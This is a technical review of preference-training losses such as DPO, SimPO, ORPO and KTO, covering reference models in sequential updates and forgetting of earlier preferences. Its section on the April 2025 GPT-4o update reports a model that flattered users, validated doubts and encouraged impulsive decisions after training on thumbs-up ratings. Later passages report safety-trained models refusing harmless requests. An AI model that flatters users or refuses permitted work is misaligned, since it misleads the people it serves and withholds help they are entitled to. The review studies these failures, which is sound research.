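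The loss averages log-probability over tokens because every additional token lowers a response's total. If the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, a loss on the totals has to inflate the probability of long text to rank the chosen response higher. Without the averaging, the model produced long, repetitive answers. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Setting γ to zero instead gave 16.8%, and DPO scored 15.1%. Raising γ kept improving how accurately the model ranked new pairs, but the quality of its answers rose and then fell.

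SimPO ran about 20% faster than a common implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory. Storing the probabilities from DPO's reference model in advance removes SimPO's memory advantage.

The drawback is that SimPO's loss has no explicit term to keep the policy close to the previous one. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models to limit drift, and in their experiments the policy did stay fairly close to its starting point. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a stronger warning that developers can never train SimPO to convergence.

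SimPO's lack of a reference model seems a real disadvantage for a model that has already been through several updates, because nothing in the loss refers to what earlier rounds achieved. However, SimPO measures the same quantity in every round, even when developers change models, so a replayed pair that the policy already separates widely will produce only a small gradient. Both the disadvantage and the benefit are inferences from the formula.

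### One pair under three losses

Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response of 50 tokens a log-probability of −60 nats and a rejected response of 40 tokens a log-probability of −40. The averages are −1.2 and −1.0 per token, so the rejected response starts out more probable per token. Let β be 0.1 for DPO and IPO. For SimPO, let β be 2 and γ be 1, both within the ranges Meng and colleagues recommend.

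The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the pair's two responses apart as their log-probabilities change. Each value is a percentage of that loss's starting push.

| Change in log-probability (chosen, rejected) | Gap | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| +2, −3 | 5 | 76% | 0% | 95% |
| +5, −24 | 29 | 10% | −480% | 62% |
| +10, −80 | 90 | 0.02% | −1,700% | 6% |

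IPO stops widening the gap at 5 nats and narrows any gap larger than that. IPO alone would never reach the last two rows, but a model might reach them through earlier training with another loss. DPO and SimPO never completely stop widening the gap.

In the third row, SimPO's reward difference equals γ, yet the push is still at 62%. So although γ is called a target, it delays the fading of the push rather than marking where it stops.

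SimPO also depends more on the starting model than DPO and IPO do. If the average log-probabilities per token had been −1.0 for the chosen response and −3.0 for the rejected one, SimPO's first updates would have been close to zero, while those of DPO and IPO would have been at full strength.

### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges preference training with SFT to address a side effect of SFT. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen responses in a dialogue dataset, the rejected responses became more probable too. SFT teaches the model the general style of the data, which chosen and rejected responses share, and doesn't penalise the rejected ones.

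ORPO adds that penalty:

loss = −log p(chosen) + λ × [−log sigmoid(log(odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)))]

Here log p is the average log-probability per token, and the odds are p / (1 − p). In the pair above, p is 0.30 for the chosen response and 0.37 for the rejected one, which gives odds of 0.43 and 0.58. The SFT term is then 1.2 and the preference term 0.85. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. With λ at 0.1, the preference term adds 0.085 to the loss, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a small correction for preferences.

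ORPO saves a training stage as well as a reference model, which is attractive for a base model that has had neither SFT nor preference training. It is less attractive for a model that developers have already aligned, because it would pull the model towards reproducing the new chosen responses word for word, with no term that favours its earlier behaviour. This too is an inference, since Hong and colleagues did not test repeated updates.

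### KTO

All the losses so far need two responses to the same prompt. Products more often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the single response that a user saw. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation for such data. They took the idea from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one response is

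good response: λ_good × [1 − sigmoid(implicit reward − z)]

bad response: λ_bad × [1 − sigmoid(z − implicit reward)]

KTO uses the same implicit reward as DPO. The reference point z is beta times an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To estimate the divergence with little compute, KTO matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. If the policy makes a good response more probable only by making everything in its style more probable, z rises too and the loss barely improves, so the policy has to learn what is good about that particular response.

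KTO treats z as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes training steadier. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that the procedure therefore doesn't strictly minimise the stated loss, and that this could in principle interfere with convergence.

The gradient is strongest when the implicit reward equals z, and weakens as the reward moves above or below it. If a good response has an implicit reward 3 below z, its weight is less than a fifth of the maximum. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair with a margin of −3 about 95% of its maximum weight. KTO therefore tends to learn little from examples that contradict what the model has learned. This helps if the examples are mislabelled, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can also fail to learn from difficult examples that are correct.

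The same property could slow an update that reverses an old preference. If developers keep the original reference model, the responses they now want may start with very negative implicit rewards, where KTO changes the model least. The KTO paper does not test this case.

Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly tested KTO by splitting existing preference pairs into good and bad responses. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also coped with very unbalanced data. They discarded 90% of the good responses when training Llama 7B, gave the remaining ones more weight, and still got a better model than with DPO. In another test they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data and left no pairs. The resulting model beat the benchmark's reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data, a difference within the margin of error.

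This makes KTO the natural choice for updating a model from thumbs-up and thumbs-down logs, though the paper didn't test it on product logs or over several rounds. Such logs may well contain the bias towards supportive answers that Lambert partly blames for GPT-4o's flattery. When users disagree, KTO with its default weights favours the majority, which Ethayarajh and colleagues note conflicts with many theories of fairness.

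Two of the KTO paper's recommendations are relevant to updates. KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, so developers who switch from DPO shouldn't keep the same one. If the starting model is already well aligned, the paper suggests a beta between 0.1 and 0.5, higher than its usual 0.1.

### Comparisons under matched tuning

In 2024, new losses tended to score best in the papers that introduced them. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO beat DPO by 13.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Meng and colleagues found that DPO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their setups, and that SimPO beat both. The two teams used different benchmarks, but they also put different amounts of effort into tuning each method.

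Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove that problem by starting every method from the same SFT model and testing at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. They also gave ORPO a separate SFT stage and its own beta, and both changes improved it. After tuning, every other method performed about as well as DPO or worse.

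Losses that compare two responses directly, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, did better than losses that score each response separately, and this difference mattered most. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute it to biases that belong to the prompt. If a prompt makes both responses look good, the effect cancels in a comparison but distorts separate scores. The study did not test KTO, which also scores responses separately and so might share the weakness, at least when pairs are available.

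*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is a larger study with less careful tuning. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested it on GSM8K. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO came closest to a significant improvement, at 53.9%, but with so many comparisons a difference of that size could be due to chance. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. With 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO came first at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%.

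Li used the same settings throughout, including a beta of 0.1 for SimPO, although Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. At 0.1, SimPO's gradient hardly shrinks as the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses grows. This might explain SimPO's poor result with the small model, but not why it did best with the large one. The experiment is decent evidence that switching from DPO to another loss rarely brings a large gain without further tuning, but it is weak evidence about SimPO.

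Even within DPO, results depend on the hyperparameters. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family on a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. Loss on held-out pairs predicted benchmark performance poorly. If these findings hold for sequential updates, developers will need to retune for each new batch of preferences and judge the results by the model's answers rather than by held-out loss.

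The data can also matter more than the loss. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. In theory, if the rejected responses come from the reference model and beta is 1, the best policy under DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen responses.

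It therefore makes sense to choose a loss mainly for the feedback it accepts and how it limits changes to the model. In the table below, a finite target means that the loss at some point stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart. For SLiC-HF and RRHF, this applies only to the ranking term, because their SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response.

| Loss | Data needed | Reference model | Target |
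|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Unlimited |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Finite: a margin of 0.5 |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Unlimited, with a push that fades at both extremes |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Unlimited; γ only delays the fading |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Unlimited |
| SLiC-HF | Pairs | No | Finite: a lead of δ nats |
| RRHF | Pairs or longer rankings | No | Finite: any lead in average log-probability |

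## Updating preferences in sequence: the role of the reference model

In a first round of DPO, IPO or KTO, the reference model is normally the model that training started from. When developers train the model again on new preferences, they can keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy. In theory, this choice determines whether the model retains the earlier preferences.

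### The set-up and three kinds of update

Suppose preference datasets D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on arrive in order. Training starts from a policy π_0, usually an SFT model, and stage t trains π_(t−1) on D_t to produce π_t. *COPR* (2024), which proposes a way to protect earlier preferences, uses this setup and assumes that developers can keep only part of each old dataset.

The new data may be more evidence about a preference the model already has, as when a developer buys another batch of helpfulness comparisons. They may add a preference, such as harmlessness after helpfulness. They may also reverse a preference, as when a company lifts a ban on a topic, and then the model is meant to forget the old one.

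Continual learning usually aims to minimise total loss over all tasks so far, which makes little sense when a preference has been reversed. Chen and colleagues therefore write that alignment methods have to reweight competing preferences and cannot treat everything learned earlier as equally worth keeping.

It is not always obvious whether a dataset adds a preference or reverses an earlier one. Harmlessness data could do either to a model trained on helpfulness, because the two can call for opposite answers to a dangerous request. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset with a part for each, the harmlessness data adds a preference. Bhandari and colleagues found that the two parts share fewer than 1% of their prompts and that no pair of responses has opposite labels in the two.

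### What the reference model does in the ideal case

Suppose the preferences in D_t follow a reward r_t, and each stage reaches its best possible policy. That policy is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and normalised. If the reference model is the previous policy, then

π_t(y|x) = π_(t−1)(y|x) × exp(r_t(x, y)/beta) / Z_t(x)

The previous policy has the same form, with π_(t−2) and r_(t−1) on the right-hand side. Substituting repeatedly until only π_0 is left gives

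π_t(y|x) = π_0(y|x) × exp([r_1(x, y) + … + r_t(x, y)]/beta) / Z(x)

so every earlier reward still counts in full. If the reference model is always π_0, the result is instead

π_t(y|x) = π_0(y|x) × exp(r_t(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

and the earlier rewards have vanished. It makes no difference that stage t started from π_(t−1), because the best policy depends on the reference model and not on where training began.

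In this example, π_0 gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and beta is 1. Stage 1 gives B a reward of 1 and the others 0. The probabilities become 0.330, 0.538 and 0.132, so B becomes more likely than A. The table shows the results of stage 2 for each kind of update.

| Update in stage 2 | Reward | Previous policy as reference (A, B, C) | Original model as reference (A, B, C) |
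|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference again | B: 1 | 0.171, 0.760, 0.069 | 0.330, 0.538, 0.132 |
| Added preference | C: 1 | 0.269, 0.439, 0.292 | 0.372, 0.223, 0.405 |
| Reversed preference | B: −1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.617, 0.136, 0.247 |

When stage 2 adds a preference for C, the model trained with the moving reference still ranks B above A, whereas the model trained with the fixed reference goes back to ranking A above B, as it would have without stage 1.

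The moving reference works less well for the other updates. If stage 2 only repeats the preference for B, its effect is added twice. After five such stages, B would have a probability of 98%, the same as after a single stage with beta at 0.2. If stage 2 reverses the preference with equal strength, the two rewards cancel and the policy returns to π_0. The policy would need another stage on the same data to move as far towards the new preference as it does in one stage with the fixed reference.

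The right choice of reference model depends on what the new comparisons record. If they cover only new preferences, the moving reference adds these to what the model has already learned. If labellers judge each response by everything the developer now wants, the fixed reference gives the intended policy, and the moving one counts the unchanged preferences again.

The reference model can also be a mix of the previous policy and π_0. Suppose its log-probabilities are a weighted average, with weight w on the previous policy and 1 − w on π_0. The reward from k stages ago then counts w^k times as much as the latest one. With w at 0.5, a preference from three stages ago has an eighth of its original influence. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) does something similar in three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. After each round, it merges the current and past policies in learned proportions and uses the result as the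 next reference model. It merges the models' parameters rather than their log-probabilities, so the formula applies only roughly.

### Why real updates depart from the ideal

The formulas apply to each prompt separately, and a new dataset covers only some prompts. If D_2 contains no medical questions, the DPO loss in stage 2 has no term for them. On those questions, the loss therefore doesn't hold the policy at π_1 with a moving reference or pull it back to π_0 with a fixed one. The KL penalty in RL likewise covers only the prompts used in training.

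The policy can still change on those questions, since the same weights produce all its answers. The direction and size of the change depend on how the network generalises, which the formulas do not describe. Bhandari and colleagues used the previous policy as the reference model throughout, and in some settings performance on the earlier objective still fell. The choice of reference model therefore matters most when new data revisit old prompts or very similar ones.

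Because DPO has no finite target for the margin, how much a stage adds to the sum of rewards also depends on the amount of data, the learning rate and the number of steps. A long second stage can outweigh a short first one even if people hold both preferences equally strongly.

The choice of reference model does change the DPO gradient when a pair's label is reversed. Suppose stage 1 widened the log-probability gap between two responses by 30 nats with beta at 0.1, and D_2 contains the same pair with its label switched. With the original model as the reference, the pair starts stage 2 with a margin of −3 and 95% of the maximum gradient weight. With the previous policy as the reference, it starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 50%. To bring the weight down to 5%, the policy has to move about 59 nats in the first case and 29 in the second, which is only about enough to undo stage 1.

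With a moving reference, the total distance from π_0 can also keep growing, because each stage measures change from its own starting point. A limit that seems strict within one stage may therefore allow a large total change over many. For example, if each of five stages raises the log-probability of a response by 2 nats, the response becomes about 7.4 times as likely at each stage and ends up about 22,000 times as likely as it was under π_0.

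This resetting also affects how developers should measure retention. Suppose an old pair has a margin of 3 relative to π_0 after stage 1 and 2 after stage 2. Relative to the stage 2 reference, its margin is −1, which looks like a reversed preference, although the model has kept most of the original gain. Bhandari and colleagues avoid this problem by training with a moving reference but always evaluating against the original model.

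### Discounting old comparisons

A developer who has kept old comparisons, along with their dates, can handle changing preferences without a chain of stages. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which trains once on the whole archive but gives older pairs less weight. They replace the Bradley–Terry model's fixed scores with scores that can change over time. The policy should fit the scores at the present time step, T, so a pair labelled at step t contributes

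γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log sigmoid(margin)]

to the loss, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent pairs, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO. With γ at 0.95, the value in several of their experiments, a pair loses half its weight about every 14 steps, and one from 99 steps before the newest has a weight of 0.6%. The reference model stays fixed.

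The theory for NS-DPO covers a simplified kind of policy and assumes a known limit on how much preferences can change in total. The more they can change, the smaller γ should be. The upper bound on the shortfall in reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of preference pairs, while comparable bounds for unchanging preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times, though NS-DPO may do better in practice than the bound guarantees.

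Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data with 16 possible responses and 100 time steps, in which preferences changed gradually between steps 33 and 67. It clearly beat DPO, and its final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. Training only on the most recent third or half of the data worked about as well in the end but took more training steps.

They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on three datasets in which they had simulated a change:

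- **National opinion.** Answers to survey questions drifted from typical American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.
- **A change of judge.** One reward model labelled the earlier pairs and another the later ones. NS-DPO did much better when the switch came late and the two judges disagreed on most pairs. It matched DPO when they disagreed on 70% or fewer, and also when there was no switch.
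- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first favoured helpful responses and then safe ones. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than DPO.

In the tests with sudden changes, the gap reached 20 points. If the judge changes at step 81 of 100, only a fifth of the pairs have the new labels, and DPO mostly learns the old ones. With γ at 0.95, those pairs make up about 65% of the total weight.

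This is good evidence that discounting helps when preferences have reversed, but the tests favoured it. For the helpfulness and safety data, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which gave pairs from before the change less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. A company that has rewritten its own content rules knows this date, but nobody knows it when public opinion drifts. The tests also measured how accurately the implicit reward ranked given responses, not the quality of the models' own answers.

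Discounting by age also weakens the influence of old comparisons that still reflect current preferences. If the latest comparisons about medical advice are old, for example, they still push the policy in the right direction, but more weakly, provided no newer pair contradicts them. A developer who knows which rules have changed could instead remove or relabel only the affected pairs.

### Updating the reference model during a run

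Developers can also move the reference model within a single stage. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call this the trust region approach, and its DPO version TR-DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ training steps. A soft update happens at every step and moves the reference model's weights part of the way towards the policy's:

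new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

Updating the reference model is meant to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy's answers get worse as it moves further from the reference model. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses usually both become less likely, while responses outside the preference data become more likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this is hard to reverse because the loss flattens as margins grow. Its curvature depends partly on sigmoid(margin) × sigmoid(−margin), which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at a margin of 3. Updating the reference model brings the margins back towards 0. In a toy problem, this made the chosen responses more likely and those outside the preference data less likely, as the researchers had predicted.

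*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook that shows how to run TR-DPO with the TRL library, describes the problem as a stale reference model. It attributes this problem to a growing KL penalty, but DPO has no separate KL penalty, so it is more accurate to say that the gradient shrinks.

In the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, TR-DPO's advantage over DPO was large in some settings and absent in others. For a Llama 3 8B base model after SFT, hard updates raised the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 18.2% to 27.7%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, the same score rose only from 40.3% to 42.8%, and hard updates made no difference on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by GPT-4. These DPO scores came from an earlier paper whose set-up the team had copied. With Pythia models, hard updates usually beat DPO, but soft updates sometimes lost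 to it. For example, on summaries by the 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred TR-DPO with soft updates 40% of the time and DPO 48%.

For sequential updates, the distance from the starting policy also matters. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the trust region versions produced better answers than the ordinary ones, but they reached their best quality further from it. With α at 0.6, one of the recommended settings, the original reference makes up about 0.01% of the reference model's weights after ten steps. From then on, almost nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to the model that the stage started from. This seems acceptable in a first round of training, when there are no earlier preferences to lose. In a later round, developers would need another way to preserve what the model had learned, such as replay.

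### How developers run repeated updates

In most published accounts of repeated updates at large developers, unlike in the set-up above, each new version starts from an early checkpoint, and the older preferences survive because the data or the reward model still contains them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the loop Anthropic used for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The team trained the best policy it could and asked crowdworkers to compare that policy's responses. It then added these comparisons to all the existing ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those to train new policies, repeating the process about once a week. Bai and colleagues call this "online" training but stress that they trained a new model each time rather than training the same one further.

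They had good reason to keep the old comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance at predicting harmlessness preferences, and vice versa. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions. The newer comparisons also helped. In a controlled test with about 44,000 comparisons in each dataset, crowdworkers preferred a model trained on an even mixture of older and newer comparisons to one trained only on the oldest type.

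Keeping everything requires storing all the data and repeating the training. Meta tried a less demanding approach with Llama 2. For the first versions, it sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest model, picked the best with a reward model, and fine-tuned on those. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the third version, which learned only from the second version's samples, became worse at writing rhyming poems even though the models were improving overall. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem. The paper gives no figures, so it shows only that such losses can happen in a production loop and that replaying earlier samples seemed to help.

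*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its next family of models with DPO in six rounds, collecting new preferences for each. In every round, Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data so far. For each prompt, it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers, mostly from the best model of the previous round, and used the reward model to choose one. It fine-tuned a pre-trained checkpoint on the chosen answers and other data, then ran DPO mainly on the latest batches of comparisons, with beta at 0.1.

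Llama 3 is poor evidence about whether DPO alone preserves earlier preferences. Its DPO stage used mostly new pairs, but older preferences still influenced the model through the reward model and the answers it selected. Each round's SFT also began from a pre-trained checkpoint, so the policy did not drift further with every round.

Meta used only the latest batches of preference data for DPO because they came from models close to the one being trained. It made the prompts harder as the models improved. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred each chosen response, and Meta discarded pairs with only a slight preference. To keep training stable, it excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss and added an SFT loss on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2. It also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

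*SAEExplainer* (2026), a smaller project, follows the moving-reference recipe exactly to train a language model to explain features found inside other neural networks. After SFT, it runs a first round of DPO with the SFT model as the reference. The resulting model generates new preference pairs, then serves as both the starting point and the reference for a second round. Both rounds have the same goal, so the second adds more data on the same preference. The second round uses fresher pairs, but in the ideal case it would otherwise have the same effect as halving beta.

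Bhandari and colleagues say that a moving reference mirrors practical fine-tuning pipelines. That is probably truer of teams that adapt a released model than of the companies that build one. A hospital that adds its own preferences to an open model from Meta has the aligned model but not Meta's comparisons, so it cannot retrain on the combined data. Any method it uses to preserve the earlier preferences must work without most of the original data.

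### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Older preferences can weaken even when a developer retrains from the base model and keeps every earlier training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, all of which OpenAI calls sycophancy.

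OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it took a pre-trained base model and ran SFT, then RL with several rewards that it weighted, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as fresher data and changes to the use of memory.

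Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had said in its first statement a few days earlier, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small shift in weights can have a large effect because the best policy depends exponentially on the total reward. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2. If beta is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the honest answer by about 55 in the first case and by about 0.14 in the second. (These numbers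 are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

The older signal was still there, but other signals outweighed it. This was not catastrophic forgetting, since by OpenAI's account the training did not start from the previous aligned model. DPO would have the same problem. If a developer adds a large batch of pairs from user ratings to an existing dataset, the older pairs make up a smaller share of the loss, and with a moving reference the new reward is added to the earlier ones. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not shown how much each change contributed.

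OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours.

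## What later training does to earlier preferences

A second round of DPO can weaken an earlier preference, leave it largely intact or strengthen it. Bhandari and colleagues observed all three outcomes when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preferences in turn. They used four datasets and both orders, which makes eight runs:

- **HH-RLHF:** helpfulness and harmlessness.
- **HelpSteer2:** verbosity, which favours more detailed responses, and coherence.
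- **PKU-SafeRLHF:** helpfulness and harmlessness again, but many of the harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer.
- **UltraFeedback:** instruction following and honesty.

Each stage was a single pass through roughly 1,900 to 9,000 pairs, with LoRA and a beta of 0.3. Training used a moving reference, but all margins below are measured on held-out pairs, relative to the original Llama model.

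They also reported accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. A positive margin means training has moved the model towards the chosen response, so the original model scores 50% by definition. The table shows what happened to the first preference when the model trained on the second.

| Dataset | First preference | Margin, before and after stage 2 | Accuracy, before and after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
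| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
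| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on a second preference reversed part of the accuracy gain on the first. Helpfulness kept about a third of its gain after training on harmlessness, while harmlessness kept about two thirds after training on helpfulness.

The two UltraFeedback preferences are nearly the same, so the results only appear to show excellent retention. Training on honesty alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%, slightly higher than training on instruction following did. The second stage was therefore mostly further training on the first preference, and a moving reference should then make the margins accumulate.

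### Forgetting or a side effect?

Bhandari and colleagues also measured each preference after the model had trained only on the other one. Their figures therefore let us compare how the same training changes a preference in the original model and in a model that has already learned it, although they do not make this comparison themselves.

| Training on | Preference measured | Change in margin, original model | Change in margin, model that had learned the preference |
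|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| Honesty | Instruction following | +6.152 | +6.919 |
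| Instruction following | Honesty | +7.471 | +7.783 |

In most rows the two changes are similar. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowers the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not the model has already had helpfulness training. This suggests that much of the apparent forgetting occurs because the new data would make any model less helpful, not because it erases what the first stage taught. The similarity also fits the ideal case for a moving reference. Coherence is the clearest exception, since verbosity training harms it only in the model that was first trained for coherence.

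Refusals are a likely reason harmlessness data have this side effect. *Suan* (2026), which proposes a new loss for safety training, reports that DPO and IPO often make models refuse harmless requests. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that models trained for safety often give stock refusals with little information.

### When margin and accuracy disagree

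After harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin roughly doubled, yet accuracy fell by almost 10 percentage points. Both can happen because accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, so large increases on some pairs can raise the average even as other pairs turn negative.

Suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1.2 and three have a margin of −0.7. The average margin is 0.63 and accuracy is 70%. Further training then spreads the margins out, so that six pairs are at 4 and four are at −3. The average margin rises to 1.2 and accuracy falls to 60%.

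Something similar probably happened here, because harmlessness training on this dataset changes margins a lot. When the original model was trained on harmlessness alone, its average helpfulness margin reached 0.761, but its accuracy was only 51.4%. Perhaps the margin grew sharply where the more helpful response was also the safer one and shrank where it was not. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of lost helpfulness, which seems right.

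A fall in margin can also be a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. The margin fell by 7% for verbosity and by 24% for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, but accuracy fell by almost the same amount, 6.0 and 5.6 points respectively. Doubling a margin of 8 hardly changes the predicted win rate, which is already 99.97%.

Differences in training length also make the datasets harder to compare. Each UltraFeedback stage took 875 steps, compared with about 281 for HH-RLHF and 58 to 69 for HelpSteer2. But HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF used the same settings, so the gap between their harmlessness margins reflects differences in the data.

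### Changes in individual pairs

When accuracy is averaged over all pairs, gains on some can cancel losses on others, so Bhandari and colleagues followed each pair separately. They scored each pair by the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. They then divided the pairs into quarters by their scores after stage 1 and compared the quarters.

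| Dataset | First preference | Pairs that improved | Average change | Change in lowest quarter | Change in highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 39.3% | −0.042 | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 47.5% | −0.013 | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 60.9% | +0.023 | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 43.1% | +0.004 | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 51.3% | +0.024 | +0.017 | +0.064 |
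| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 71.8% | +0.080 | +0.032 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 80.8% | +0.314 | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 78.3% | +0.332 | +0.019 | +1.027 |

The average was most misleading for coherence. It barely changed, but most pairs got worse, and the pairs with the lowest scores gained while those with the highest lost. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness fell most among the pairs on which the model had most strongly favoured the chosen response, but on UltraFeedback those pairs gained most.

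The score does not use a reference model, so a pair may be in the top quarter because the original Llama model already favoured the chosen response, not because stage 1 taught it to. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the losses among the top-scoring pairs, since any pairs that scored highly partly by chance would tend to score lower after further training. Whether a preference appears to improve can also depend on the measure. Verbosity improved on most pairs by this score, but its accuracy and its margin relative to the original model both fell.

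Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that forgetting should be counted example by example, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer as the share it answers wrongly before and correctly afterwards. The standard backward transfer (BWT) score instead combines the two.

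On multiple-choice questions, some of these flips are only lucky guesses that did not recur. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of such flips is

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

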